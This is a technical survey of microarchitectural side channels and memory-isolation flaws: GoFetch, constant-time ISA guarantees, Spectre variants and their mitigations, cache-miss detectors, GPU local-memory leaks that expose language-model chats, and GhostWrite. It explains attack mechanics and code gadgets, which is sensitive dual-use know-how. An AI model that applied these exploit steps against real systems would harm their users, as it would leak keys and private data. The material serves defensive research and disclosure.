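A prefetcher is part of a processor that predicts which memory a program will need next and loads it into the cache early. Classical prefetchers base the prediction on the addresses the program has already accessed, which do not depend on secrets in constant-time code. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also examines the values the program loads. If a value looks like a pointer, the prefetcher fetches the memory it would point to. This helps programs that follow chains of pointers, such as linked lists, but it also lets the processor use a secret as an address when the program never does.

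Suppose a program stores y = s XOR x, where s is a secret and x is another party's input, and later reads y back. The other party can choose x so that y looks like a pointer only if a guess about s is right. The prefetcher fetches the memory at y if y looks like a pointer, and another process on the same machine can detect the fetch by timing its own memory accesses.

An earlier project, Augury, had found such a prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors. It appeared to activate only when a program stepped through an array of pointers and followed each one, which cryptographic code seldom does. In *GoFetch* (March 2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues found that a single load is enough to activate it on the M1. The prefetcher follows any pointer-like value in the cache line that the load brings in, even if the program never uses that value. They extracted keys from four implementations written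 to be constant-time: OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange, Go's RSA decryption, Kyber, and the signature scheme Dilithium.

The project also examined other chips and looked for ways to switch the prefetcher off. The table combines the paper's results with later updates on the *GoFetch* website. DIT and DOIT are processor settings for constant-time execution.

| Processor | Behaviour of the prefetcher | Keys extracted | What turns it off |
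|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 | follows any loaded value that looks like a pointer | yes | a configuration bit that only the kernel can set; DIT does not work |
| Apple M2 | similar to the M1 and also exploitable | none reported | the same bit; DIT does not work |
| Apple M3 | similar to the M1 and also exploitable | none reported | DIT |
| Intel 13th generation (Raptor Lake) | acts under narrower conditions | no, these attacks fail | DOIT |

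The developer Hector Martin found the configuration bit for the M1 and M2 in April 2024, but macOS did not support it at the time. A library that sets DIT is therefore protected from the prefetcher on an M3 but not on an M1 or M2. The result for Raptor Lake is also narrower than it looks, because *Peek-a-Walk*, follow-up work announced on the *GoFetch* website in December 2024, describes how Intel's prefetcher behaves and shows that it can leak information even when the value it follows is not a valid pointer.

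On the M1, only the four performance cores have the prefetcher that causes the leak. A program can lose its protection when the operating system moves it from an efficiency core to a performance core, even though the binary and the machine stay the same. The Kyber and Dilithium developers agreed that keeping the code on efficiency cores could be a short-term fix, but that the long-term fix has to come from hardware.

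Others considered the threat minor. The attacker must run code on the victim's machine, and OpenSSL's developers do not try to defend against such attacks. Go's cryptography team rated the severity low. Nobody knows how many other programs are exposed, because someone has to study each algorithm by hand to see whether an attacker can make its intermediate values look like pointers.

### What Arm, Intel and RISC-V guarantee

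Programmers writing constant-time code need to know which instructions are safe to use on secrets. Bernstein and colleagues found KyberSlash1 while verifying a Rust version of ML-KEM in F\*, a language whose type checker can reject secret inputs to any operation on a list. The checker flagged KyberSlash1's division because division was on the list, which the programmers have to review for each platform. For decades, such lists came from manuals and measurements of existing chips, which don't guarantee how future chips will behave.

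Processor designers now publish lists of instructions whose timing is meant not to depend on the data they process. Arm introduced Data Independent Timing (DIT) in 2020. Intel described its Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT) mode in May 2022 in *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance*. RISC-V, an open instruction set that many companies implement, has had the Zkt extension since November 2021. The comparison below draws on *Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) and on the Arm and RISC-V specifications.

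| | Arm DIT | Intel DOIT mode | RISC-V Zkt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The time of a listed instruction does not depend on the data in its registers or on the condition flags. The time of a load or store does not depend on the value it moves. | The time of a listed instruction does not depend on its data, and that data does not affect the time of other instructions. | The time of a listed instruction does not depend on its data. |
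| Who enables it | any program, for itself | the operating system, or a user with access to Linux's `msr` driver | nobody, since it is always on if the chip has it |
| What stays outside | unlisted instructions, and all instructions while the bit is off | division, rotation, floating point, effects of addresses, power and clock frequency | division, loads, stores, branches, floating point, value prediction |
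| Changes to the list | instructions removed at least six times between December 2021 and December 2024 | none, apart from a clarification | none |

All three still require the programmer to keep secrets out of branch conditions and memory addresses. Intel's list and Zkt also would not have prevented KyberSlash, because both omit division instructions.

Unlike Zkt, the two settings are off by default, as LWN notes. Arm's *DIT, Data Independent Timing* (2026) says that while DIT is off, the architecture "makes no statement about the timing properties of any instructions". Biggers (2023) warned in *Data operand dependent timing on Intel and Arm CPUs* that by default, additions, XORs and AES instructions are not guaranteed to run in constant time, although programmers had always treated them as constant-time. Intel engineer Dave Hansen confirmed in a discussion of the proposed Linux patch *x86: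 enable Data Operand Independent Timing Mode* that the setting affects every instruction on Intel's list, including XOR.

In practice, XOR probably takes constant time on all of these chips for now. Intel processors older than Ice Lake lack the mode and behave as if it were always on for the listed instructions. An Intel employee told Linux developers that the mode exists mainly to leave room for future optimisations. On Raptor Lake, however, it already turns off the data-dependent prefetcher, and Intel expects it to slow future processors more. Hansen (2023) argued against leaving it on for the whole system because, in Intel's view, code written without timing attacks in mind would only run slower.

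On Arm, Linux has turned DIT on inside the kernel since version 6.2.1. User programs have to turn it on themselves. They could already do so before the kernel change, according to *arm64: Enable data independent timing (DIT) in the kernel*, but many did not. PuTTY, a widely used remote login program, contained constant-time cryptography but did not turn DIT on until version 0.83.

Arm has also removed instructions from its list, so a developer who followed it in 2021 could have used instructions that future chips need not keep constant-time. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues argue that this defeats much of the list's purpose, which was to make software safe on future processors. They also found that Arm's pages sometimes contradicted one another about which instructions were on the list. Arm's *DIT, Data Independent Timing* (2024) had separate guarantees for individual instructions and for loads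 and stores, while the 2026 text has one guarantee for whole sequences of code. Neither text's description of the DIT bit mentions prefetchers, which is consistent with DIT stopping Apple's prefetcher on only one of the three chips.

If a chip claims RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024), every listed instruction it implements must run in constant time, without software having to turn on a setting. The list covers basic arithmetic, shifts, logic, multiplication and the scalar cryptographic instructions. RISC-V's *Zvkt Extension* (2024) does the same for vector instructions. Developers still have to check that a chip claims Zkt, because the specification gives no guarantee for other chips, even for simple logic operations. Loads are not on the list, so the specification does not appear to forbid a prefetcher like Apple's.

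The new guarantees often don't cover code written to the older rules. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues extended the type checker of Jasmin, a language for high-assurance cryptography, to reject any unlisted Intel instruction that handles a secret. They applied it to 44 implementations in the library Libjade, all of which already avoided secret-dependent branches and addresses. Only 19 passed. The others usually failed because they used rotation, which moves the bits of a word around in a circle. Several ciphers use it in every round.

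Replacing each rotation with two shifts and an OR made the code compliant but slower. On an Intel 11700K, the non-vectorised version of the ChaCha20 cipher went from 97,222 to 161,288 cycles for 16 KiB of data, an increase of 66%. Part of the slowdown came from freeing a register for the extra step. The hash function SHA3-256 became 32% slower. Most vectorised code already passed or needed only changes that added little running time. The 25 failing implementations rely on rotation or other unlisted instructions taking constant time, which Intel has not guaranteed, but these results don't show that they leak on any existing chip.

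Some vector instructions on Intel's list take a variable time on certain processors under some values of MXCSR, a register that controls floating-point behaviour. Intel lists the affected processors and does not expect future ones to have the problem. Modern processors also change their clock frequency with power consumption, which depends in turn on the data, so an instruction that always takes the same number of cycles can still take a variable time. Intel states that its guarantee does not cover this effect.

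### Withholding precise timers

Another defence makes the timing differences harder to measure without removing them. Operating systems and processors increasingly limit timer resolution or keep ordinary programs from reading the cycle counter. Reading a value from main memory can take a few hundred cycles longer than reading it from the cache, a difference too small for a coarse clock to show in a single measurement.

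This defence works only if the attacker has no source of information besides the restricted timers, and the other sources available depend on the processor. *A Security RISC* (2023) examined the two commercially available 64-bit RISC-V chips found in most RISC-V systems that ran ordinary Linux at the time. Both let unprivileged programs read a count of retired (completed) instructions. The paper's CycleDrift attack uses this count to detect activity in the operating system's kernel. An administrator who carried over a policy from another architecture and restricted only the clock would leave this counter open. Some chips can be configured to block access to it, but the administrator has to know that the counter exists.

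*RISCy Cache Coherence*, presented at the IEEE security conference in May 2026, describes a more recent attack that needs no timer or counter. The attack relies on the separate caches that processors keep for instructions and data. On many RISC-V, Arm and LoongArch processors, a program that overwrites one of its own instructions changes only the data cache at first. The processor runs the old instruction if the instruction cache still holds it, and the new one otherwise. The program can therefore tell from its own result whether the old instruction was in the instruction cache. The paper also extends the method to the data cache using speculative execution.

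Of the 18 microarchitectures tested, 12 were affected. The demonstrated attacks recovered an AES key, read memory through a Spectre variant on all three architectures, and captured user input through shared libraries on Android. They were at least as reliable as earlier attacks that use a timer. Making the clock coarser does not hide the state of the cache on these 12 designs. Software mitigations exist, but fully preventing the attacks probably requires hardware changes.

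The attack reveals which lines are in the cache, so it cannot expose secrets that do not affect a program's cache use. Constant-time code therefore still protects against it, unless a data-dependent prefetcher or speculative execution brings secret-dependent lines into the cache. Code that relied on a coarse clock instead is not protected.

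## Why speculative-execution fixes work on one processor and fail on another

Constant-time code keeps secrets out of the branches and memory addresses on the path the program takes. After a misprediction, the processor briefly runs a different path, on which the same code may load a secret and use it as an address. Kocher and colleagues described these attacks in January 2018 and named them Spectre. Every fix since relies on microarchitectural details of how a processor makes predictions or holds instructions back.

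### Two predictions an attacker can steer

One form of Spectre exploits a bounds check:

```c
if (i < n)
    y = table[a[i] * 64];
```

The attacker chooses `i`. After many calls with valid values, the processor predicts that the check will succeed. The attacker then passes an `i` that reaches past the end of `a`, for example to a byte of a key, when `n` is not in the cache. While it waits for `n`, the processor reads the secret byte and loads a line of `table` whose position depends on that byte. When `n` arrives, the processor discards the results, but the line stays in the cache, and its position reveals the byte. This is Spectre v1, or Spectre-PHT, after the pattern history table that records past branch outcomes.

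The other form exploits indirect branches, jumps to an address held in a register or in memory. Compilers use them for calls through function pointers. The processor predicts the destination from its branch target buffer, a record of where earlier jumps went. An attacker can fill this buffer from an ordinary program so that the kernel's next indirect jump speculatively lands on a gadget. A gadget is a piece of existing kernel code that reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache. This attack is known as Spectre v2, Spectre-BTB or branch target injection.

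A return is also a jump to an address in memory, but processors normally predict it with a separate structure, the return stack buffer. Each call adds its return address to the buffer, and each return removes the most recent one.

### The setting behind AMD's LFENCE

A speculation barrier between the bounds check and the loads stops Spectre v1. In the formal model of *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era* (2019), no instruction after the barrier can execute until every earlier one has retired (made its results permanent). The processor must therefore evaluate `i < n` before it can start either load.

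Intel recommends its LFENCE instruction for blocking speculative execution. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) objected that Intel had designed LFENCE to order memory loads, and that nobody outside the company could audit which other operations it delayed. However, Intel documents in its manual that no later instruction begins until LFENCE completes, so on Intel processors the fix relies on behaviour the vendor guarantees.

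On most AMD processors of the time, LFENCE by default only made later loads wait for earlier loads, and did not make any instruction wait for a branch. In January 2018 AMD advised operating systems to set bit 1 of configuration register C001_1029. With the bit set, the processor sends no further instructions for execution until the LFENCE is the oldest instruction in progress. Linux sets the bit at boot, but an ordinary program cannot set or read it. The same binary, with an LFENCE after every bounds check, could be safe on one AMD machine and exposed on another with an identical chip if only the first machine's operating system had set the bit. Newer AMD processors always treat LFENCE as a full barrier and report this to software.

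Even a reliable barrier protects only the code where someone inserts it. In another variant, Spectre v4 (also called Spectre-STL), the processor lets a load run ahead of an earlier store to the same address, so the load briefly reads the old value. *Spectre is here to stay* points out that v4 might require a barrier before every vulnerable load.

### Retpoline and the prediction of returns

Google's Paul Turner published the best-known software fix for Spectre v2, retpoline, in January 2018. The compiler replaces each indirect jump with a return. If the destination is in the x86-64 register `rax`, the sequence is:

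```asm
    call  setup
trap:
    pause
    lfence
    jmp   trap
setup:
    mov   %rax, (%rsp)
    ret
```

The `call` stores the address of `trap` in two places, the call stack in memory and the return stack buffer. The `mov` overwrites the copy in memory with the real destination. At `ret`, the processor takes its prediction from the buffer and speculatively runs the loop at `trap`, which does nothing. It then reads the real destination from memory, abandons the loop and continues at that destination. The attacker's entries in the branch target buffer don't affect the prediction as long as the processor predicts returns only from the return stack buffer, but the instruction set does not require it to.

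AMD also offered a faster sequence for its own chips, LFENCE/JMP, which puts an LFENCE instruction before the ordinary indirect jump. The LFENCE ensures that the destination is already in its register when the jump starts, which leaves very little time for the processor to run instructions at a mispredicted address. *You Cannot Always Win the Race* (2022), by the Intel researchers Milburn, Sun and Kawakami, showed that AMD processors could still run enough of these instructions to leak data before the jump corrected the prediction. AMD withdrew its recommendation of LFENCE/JMP in March 2022 and advised developers to use the generic retpoline.

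Four months later Wikner and Razavi of ETH Zurich published *Retbleed* (2022), which broke retpoline's own assumption on two groups of processors, in a different way on each:

- On Intel's sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors (Skylake to Coffee Lake), a long chain of nested calls overflows the return stack buffer. The buffer is then empty before the last returns, and the processor predicts those from the branch target buffer. An attacker has to find a system call that leads to a deep enough chain.
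- On AMD's Zen 1, Zen 1+ and Zen 2, the processor can predict a return from the branch target buffer even when the return stack buffer has entries. No deep chain is necessary, so far more of the kernel's returns are open to attack.

Linux also needed a different fix for each vendor, switching the affected Intel chips to a hardware mode that restricts indirect predictions in the kernel and routing returns on AMD chips through a single protected return instruction. Wikner and Razavi measured overheads of up to 39% for the Intel patches and 14% for the AMD ones.

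AMD's later defence, Safe RET, puts a harmless entry into the return stack buffer immediately before a return uses it. The defence works only if nothing changes the buffer in between. In August 2026 Trujillo and Yan of MIT presented TONTOU, an attack that exploits this gap. According to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack that can slip past*, the gap is only two instructions long and typically lasts tens of nanoseconds. The attacker schedules timer interrupts at high frequency until one lands in the gap, then uses that interrupt to poison the buffer again.

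Trujillo and Yan triggered the necessary mispredictions on Intel's Cascade Lake Refresh and Arrow Lake and on AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 4, but they built the complete exploit on Zen 2. The exploit found and leaked Linux's password-hash file in five of ten runs. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations* reports that it leaked 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy, and that the attack is harder on Intel because it needs particular software there. AMD released a kernel patch, but Intel plans no further fix because it believes real attacks depend on too many conditions.

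### Predictors that separate users from the kernel

Newer processors are designed to solve the problem in hardware. Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)* explains that the predictor associates each prediction with the privilege domain in which it may apply. The kernel should then never follow a prediction that a user program created, and software needs no retpolines.

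*Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, found that Intel's processors sometimes label a branch prediction with the wrong privilege level. The predictor records a branch some time after it executes. If the program enters the kernel in the meantime, the processor can label the user's prediction as the kernel's. All Intel generations from the ninth onward, beginning with Coffee Lake Refresh, had the flaw, while the AMD and Arm chips they tested did not. Intel corrected it with a microcode update, so whether the isolation works on an Intel chip depends on the microcode version as well as the model.

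Privilege labels also don't help when both sides of an attack run at the same privilege level. Branch Target Reuse, a 2026 attack, exploits just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs and later reuse the memory for other code. The predictor can keep an entry that points to the old code, and the processor then speculatively enters the new code at the wrong place. On Linux, the attack works through classic BPF, which lets ordinary programs run small filters inside the kernel, so the old and new code both have kernel privilege.

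Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that every Intel, AMD and Arm processor tested had the underlying behaviour. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* reports that the complete Linux exploit targets only Intel. This is limited reassurance for users of other chips, because an attack on AMD or Arm may be impossible or may just not have been built yet. Linux now flushes the indirect predictor when it reuses the affected memory.

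### A barrier that RISC-V does not define

The RISC-V instruction set has no dedicated speculation barrier, and for a time the Linux kernel inserted barriers that had no effect on RISC-V processors. The kernel checks extended BPF (eBPF) programs with a verifier before running them. Where speculation could leak data, the verifier inserts an internal instruction, `BPF_NOSPEC`, which the JIT compiler for each architecture should turn into a real barrier. Gerlach (2025), in *[PATCH] riscv, bpf*, pointed out that the RISC-V compiler emitted no instruction for it.

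VeriFence, an improvement to the kernel's BPF verifier, had made this worse. The verifier used to reject programs that contained Spectre v1 gadgets and relied on `BPF_NOSPEC` only against v4. VeriFence made it accept such programs and insert barriers against v1 as well. That was reasonable on architectures whose JIT compiler emitted a working barrier, but the RISC-V compiler did not, so the kernel there ran programs it had previously refused, without protection against either variant.

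Gerlach proposed emitting `fence.i` as a stopgap, but noted that rejecting the programs again would be safer. RISC-V provides `fence.i` for programs that modify their own instructions. After it executes, the processor must not use an outdated copy of an overwritten instruction. The ordinary `fence` instruction cannot replace it in principle, because the specification requires it to order only certain memory and I/O operations. *dfence* (2026) points out that a fence with only that guarantee would not prevent leaks through channels other than memory.

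#### The objections to fence.i

Stefan O'Rear and Bo Gan doubted that `fence.i` would work. Gerhorst (2026), in *[tech-speculation-barriers] [PATCH] riscv, bpf*, quoted and answered their messages. O'Rear's central point was the difference between two kinds of barrier:

- An issue barrier keeps later instructions from starting.
- A retirement barrier lets them start but keeps their results from becoming permanent.

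Stopping Spectre v1 takes an issue barrier, but the specification of `fence.i` requires only a retirement barrier. Instructions on a mispredicted path never retire, so a chip could run the secret-dependent load, discard it as usual, and still comply with the specification. O'Rear added that an advanced design might treat `fence.i` as a no-op if it tracked overwritten instructions by other means.

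Gerhorst accepted this, but thought that even a retirement barrier could make attacks less reliable and reduce how much data they leak. The verifier also places its barriers early, before the operation that would leak the secret, which might defeat some exploits. He acknowledged that this would not provide full protection.

The case for the patch rested on measurements. Later in the thread, Gerlach (2026) agreed that the architecture guarantees only a retirement barrier, but reported that `fence.i` prevented Spectre-PHT on T-Head's C910 and C920 and SiFive's P550 because these cores drain their pipelines when they execute it. That explanation makes the result more convincing than a failed attack alone would, but the result doesn't cover the next core from either company, which could stop draining its pipeline on `fence.i` and still be a valid RISC-V processor.

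Another objection was that the fix would be slow. O'Rear estimated that a single `fence.i` could take several thousand cycles on the JH7110, a common RISC-V chip with 512 instruction-cache lines per core, compared with roughly one thousand for entering and leaving the kernel. The instruction is slow because it empties the cache, which the processor then has to refill. He suggested that disabling BPF altogether might be more practical on affected hardware. But the JH7110 uses SiFive's U74 core, which according to Gerlach executes instructions in order, is not vulnerable and needs no barrier. The JH7110 example is therefore a stronger reason not to apply the fix to every processor than to reject the fix itself.

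#### Settings for each processor

Gerlach and Gerhorst both wanted the kernel to decide whether to use these barriers based on the processor. The existing functions for skipping them work per architecture, as Gerlach (2026) explained in an earlier message, so they cannot distinguish an in-order U74 from an out-of-order P550. Gerhorst (2026) sketched a way for them to do so, but it needed a test for in-order cores that the kernel lacked. He also warned that `fence.i` might be optional in current versions of the instruction set. On a core without it, the patched compiler would generate an invalid instruction and crash the kernel. Gerlach had argued in his earlier message that every vulnerable processor the kernel supports has the instruction, but Gerhorst's warning applied to any core without it, including cores that are not vulnerable.

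Per-processor settings need maintenance, as Linux's handling of Spectre-BHB on Arm chips shows. Spectre-BHB attacks the history of recent branches, which the processor uses to choose a prediction. Linux protected only the Arm chips on a list of vulnerable models, most of them Arm's own designs. The list omitted many close variants, such as Qualcomm's Kryo cores, so the kernel treated them as safe. Phoronix's *Linux Flips Around Its Behavior For Spectre-BHB Handling On ARM64* reports that Linux 6.15 reversed the rule and treats a chip as vulnerable unless it is on a list of safe ones. At first, that list contained only the Cortex-A35, A53 and A55.

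The Linux kernel still has no sure way to select the right protection for an unknown chip. Some chips need a loop of branches that overwrites the branch history, repeated a number of times that depends on the model, and others need help from firmware. For an unknown chip, Linux defaults to the loop with the highest known count, 32, and logs a warning. It may therefore report a chip as "mitigated" when only firmware could protect it.

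#### What Linux merged

The dispute over `fence.i` was still unresolved in mid-January 2026. O'Rear thought it was impossible to define barriers for all existing and future chips under the current specifications. He proposed documenting whatever turned out to work on existing hardware while a RISC-V task group designed an extension with proper barriers for new chips. RISC-V International's proposal for that extension covers speculation on control flow, data values and data dependencies. Gerlach thought waiting was impractical because vulnerable cores were already on sale.

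Meanwhile, Linux merged a fix that needs no barrier. A system call passes the kernel a number, which the kernel uses as an index into a table of functions. An attacker could try to get an out-of-range number past the bounds check during speculative execution. According to Phoronix's *Linux Lands Safeguard For RISC-V Against Another Microarchitectural Attack Vector*, the RISC-V version of Linux 6.19-rc5 clamps the number after the check with `array_index_nospec()`, as the x86 and Arm versions already did.

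The function combines the index i with a mask. For a table of n entries on a 64-bit machine, the kernel's generic code computes

mask = ~(i | (n − 1 − i)) >> 63,

where the shift copies the sign bit into every position. If i is below n, neither i nor n − 1 − i is negative, so the mask is all ones and i is unchanged. If i is n or more, n − 1 − i is negative, the mask is zero and the index becomes zero. Even on a mispredicted path, the processor can then only reach a valid entry. The code also needs a value barrier, or the compiler could conclude from the preceding check that the mask is always all ones and delete it.

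Clamping works regardless of how a chip implements `fence.i`, but it assumes that the processor computes the mask from the real index and does not speculate on the mask's value. Linux's Arm version adds a barrier, CSDB, to prevent that speculation. Clamping also protects only the array accesses that developers have found and rewritten, so it does not replace the barriers in BPF.

### Spectre on commercial RISC-V chips

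In 2018 the RISC-V Foundation stated that none of the RISC-V chips announced by then were susceptible to Spectre. *Software Mitigation of RISC-V Spectre Attacks* (2022) reproduced attacks on speculative RISC-V cores and adapted software fixes for them. Most research, however, focused on open academic designs. In *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), Gerlach, Bognar and colleagues tested every out-of-order RISC-V processor on the market, the P550, C910 and C920, and found them all vulnerable. They also demonstrated the first Spectre attack to leak arbitrary kernel memory on real RISC-V hardware. It read 338 bytes per second from a C910, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips*.

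Gerlach and colleagues found that compilers, operating systems and applications largely lacked protections for RISC-V chips. SC Media reports that fixes from x86 and Arm do not carry over directly, partly because RISC-V chips vary so much and partly because software has few ways to detect how a chip behaves. The team measured which existing instructions stop speculation on each chip and contributed patches to Linux, whose developers accepted several of them.

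*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists some of those results for the C910 and adds new measurements for the P550 from a system of AI agents that designs and runs the experiments. The tests look for the trace that a speculative load leaves in the cache. On the C910 the speculation followed a faulting load or store, while on the P550 it followed either a fault or a wrong prediction about whether a load depends on an earlier store.

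| Instruction | Cache trace on the C910 | Cache trace on the P550 |
|---|---|---|
| `fence.i` | suppressed | weakened |
| fences that order reads | suppressed | weakened |
| `fence w,w` (orders writes) | still present | weakened |
| `fence.tso` | still present | weakened |
| reading a cycle or instruction counter | suppressed | not available, since user programs may not read these counters |

A developer who had tested only the P550 might choose `fence w,w`, which added about 10 cycles per use in a loop of stores, over `fence.i`, which added about 46. On the C910 the cheaper instruction would leave the trace intact. (The small difference on the P550 does not contradict O'Rear's estimate of thousands of cycles for the JH7110, because a short test loop has very little code to reload into the cache.)

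The P550 column is weaker evidence than the C910 column because Lyu and colleagues had no reference answers to check it against. On the C910, where they could check, 65 of their agents' 80 attempts were correct. Neither column covers mispredicted branches, the case that matters for a bounds check. Gerlach's tests of `fence.i` are the relevant evidence for that case.

Retpoline's assumption also needs a separate check on each chip. Lyu and colleagues' reference data show that the C910 does not fall back on the branch target buffer for predictions when its return stack buffer is empty. Retbleed exploited that fallback on Intel processors. Their agents could not determine whether the P550 has it.

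### Detectors that count cache misses

Some security products and research systems are designed to detect Spectre attacks as they run. They read hardware performance counters, which record events such as cache misses and mispredicted branches, and pass the values to a classifier trained on examples of attacks and normal programs. Such a detector does not stop the leak by itself. It also depends on the microarchitecture, because both attacks and normal programs produce different counts on different chips.

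Kotha (2026), in *Characterizing the Variance Envelope*, measured this on four machines: two Intel laptop processors, an Arm Cortex-A76 and an AMD Jaguar. In one comparison, the Intel i7-3537U, the Cortex-A76 and the Jaguar ran Spectre v1 at full speed with Flush+Reload, in which the attacker removes a shared line from the cache and later times its reload. The attack pushed the cache miss ratio (misses divided by accesses to the last-level cache) close to 1 on all three. The median ratio during normal activity was 0.69 on the Intel i7-3537U but 0.92 on the Jaguar, where half of the normal readings lay between 0.90 and 0.93. An alarm set at 0.85 looks reasonable on the Intel chip but would go off during most normal activity on the Jaguar.

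Kotha then trained a small neural network on the i7-3537U with no other load and applied it unchanged elsewhere. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were real with the share of attacks caught.

| Test machine | Conditions | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-3537U (used for training) | no other load | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intel i5-7200U | no other load | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Intel i7-3537U | heavy memory use by other programs | 0.54 | 0.69 |
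| Arm Cortex-A76 | attacker varies the pace of the attack | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An F1 of zero means that the network detected no attacks on the Arm chip. That test changed both the processor and the attacker's pacing, so we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the hardware. The third row shows that a detector can lose most of its value even on the machine it was trained on. The near-perfect result on the i5-7200U shows that a detector can transfer between Intel generations under quiet conditions, though the test used only one machine of each type.

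Better signals might help. On the i5-7200U, heavy memory use pushed the normal range of first-level cache misses up to 0.134, above the attack's median of 0.108. The ratio of mispredicted conditional branches still distinguished the attack from normal work, with medians of 0.008 and 0.150 respectively. Attack loops repeat the same few branches, which the processor learns to predict very well. But normal programs on the Cortex-A76 also had few mispredictions, so the signal that worked best on Intel probably separates attacks from normal work less clearly there.

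One of the attacks, Prime+Probe, worked on the Intel and Arm chips but failed on the Jaguar. Prime+Probe fills part of the cache with the attacker's data and then checks which lines the victim has displaced. The Jaguar divides its second-level cache into four banks, and the standard attack fills them too unevenly to displace the victim's data. Turning off the prefetcher restored only 12% of the timing signal, so Kotha attributes the rest of the loss to the banks. An attacker who adapted the code to this layout might still succeed.

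## Memory isolation and bit-flip protection on different chips

On some chips, a program could read or change another program's memory directly, without using a side channel. Operating systems rely on the hardware to prevent this, and most programmers assume that it does.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

A GPU, the kind of accelerator that runs most AI models, contains many compute units that work in parallel. They share the GPU's main memory, and each also has a small, fast local memory. A compute kernel copies data it needs repeatedly, such as part of a matrix, into local memory. When it finishes, the next kernel, which may belong to another user, gets the same local memory. On some GPUs, nothing erased the old contents in between.

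Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, tested 11 devices from seven vendors to see whether one program could read data that another had left in local memory. The first program fills local memory with a marker value, such as 123. The second reads local memory without writing to it first and looks for the marker. This second program can be shorter than ten lines and normally needs no special privileges.

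| Vendor | Result of the test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | leaked on all three GPUs tested | optional driver mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | leaked on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | A17 and M3 chips contain a fix; in January 2024 the iPad appeared patched, but the MacBook still leaked |
| Qualcomm | leaked on both phones tested | firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | only zeros, but Google found leaks on other models | fix released in December 2023 |
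| Arm | data other than zeros, which Arm said did not come from a leak | reported that its GPUs were unaffected |
| NVIDIA | only zeros | reported that its GPUs were unaffected |
| Intel | only zeros | none |

Previous research had found similar leaks on NVIDIA's older GPUs, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that this is why the newer ones showed none.

On AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, the reading program recovered about 5.5 MB every time it ran. Sorensen and Khlaaf used the program to eavesdrop on a chat with a 7-billion-parameter language model running in the inference engine llama.cpp. A single query leaked about 5.5 MB for each of the model's roughly 33 layers, or about 181 MB in total.

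The attacker first uses leaked weights to identify the model and, if it is open, downloads a copy. The model's last layer multiplies a 128 MB weight matrix by a 4 KB vector that depends on the conversation. The whole vector fits into local memory, where the attacker can steal it. The attacker then multiplies it by the downloaded weights to get the next piece of the model's answer. The reconstructed text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow.

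For this demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced llama.cpp's routine for the multiplication with one that keeps the vector in local memory, as optimised code usually does. With the original routine, the attack would have needed more complicated algebra. How easily a conversation leaks therefore depends on the compute kernels as well as the GPU, and a faster library could make the attack easier.

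Whether a device leaks memory also depends on the programming framework. WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the GPU, returned only zeros even on devices that leaked through other frameworks, because it initialises local memory before a program can read it. The specification of Vulkan, another framework, requires implementations to preserve the operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the original disclosure, notes that several platforms clearly violated this rule.

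#### Why erasing the memory was harder than it looks

One AMD driver, Mesa, already erased local memory after each compute kernel, but it did so with a separate kernel. An attacker's kernel could run between the two and read the data first. (TONTOU exploits a similar gap in AMD's Safe RET.) Users can instead overwrite the memory with zeros at the end of their own kernels, but the compiler may delete these writes, as C compilers do with a final `memset`. GPU code is also often deep inside libraries, so many users cannot easily find or change it.

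AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's fix, a new operating mode that prevents processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default because it slows down GPUs that several processes would otherwise share, so even an AMD server with a current driver is protected only if an administrator has turned it on. The first drivers with the fix came out in May 2024. For some Radeon cards on Windows, AMD was still aiming for October 2025, 21 months after the disclosure.

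Sorensen and Khlaaf thought large cloud providers were probably not exposed, since these providers tend to give each customer a whole GPU or a physically separate part of one. They could not confirm this, but they observed leaks between users and between Docker containers on shared Linux servers.

### An instruction that bypasses virtual memory

Processors normally isolate programs with virtual memory. Each program uses its own set of addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables that the operating system maintains. A program cannot reach memory that its page tables do not map, as long as every instruction that accesses memory goes through this translation.

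Some instructions on T-Head's XuanTie C910, one of the RISC-V cores vulnerable to Spectre, bypass memory isolation. RISC-V allows vendors to add their own instructions, and T-Head added a vector extension for processing several values at once. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) compared how different RISC-V chips respond to the same instructions and found that this extension lets an ordinary program write bytes of its choice directly to physical memory. An attacker can also use this flaw, named GhostWrite, to read any memory they want by changing a page table to include it.

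The GhostWrite attack on T-Head RISC-V CPUs bypasses the caches and leaves no trace in the performance counters, according to Michely (2024) in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, so counting cache misses could not detect it. It can also reach devices such as network cards. Tom's Hardware reports in *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* that Docker containers and other sandboxes do not stop the attack because they rely on virtual memory.

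GhostWrite is known to affect the TH1520, which uses the C910 core, and the SG2042, which uses the related C920. Tenable's *CVE-2024-44067* (2024) lists both chips and rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10. T-Head's C906 and C908 do not have GhostWrite, but each has another flaw that lets an ordinary program halt the processor. Michely notes that vendors' custom instructions have no central registry, so two RISC-V chips may interpret the same bytes as different instructions. A scan that correctly finds no dangerous instructions in a program for one chip may therefore miss them for another.

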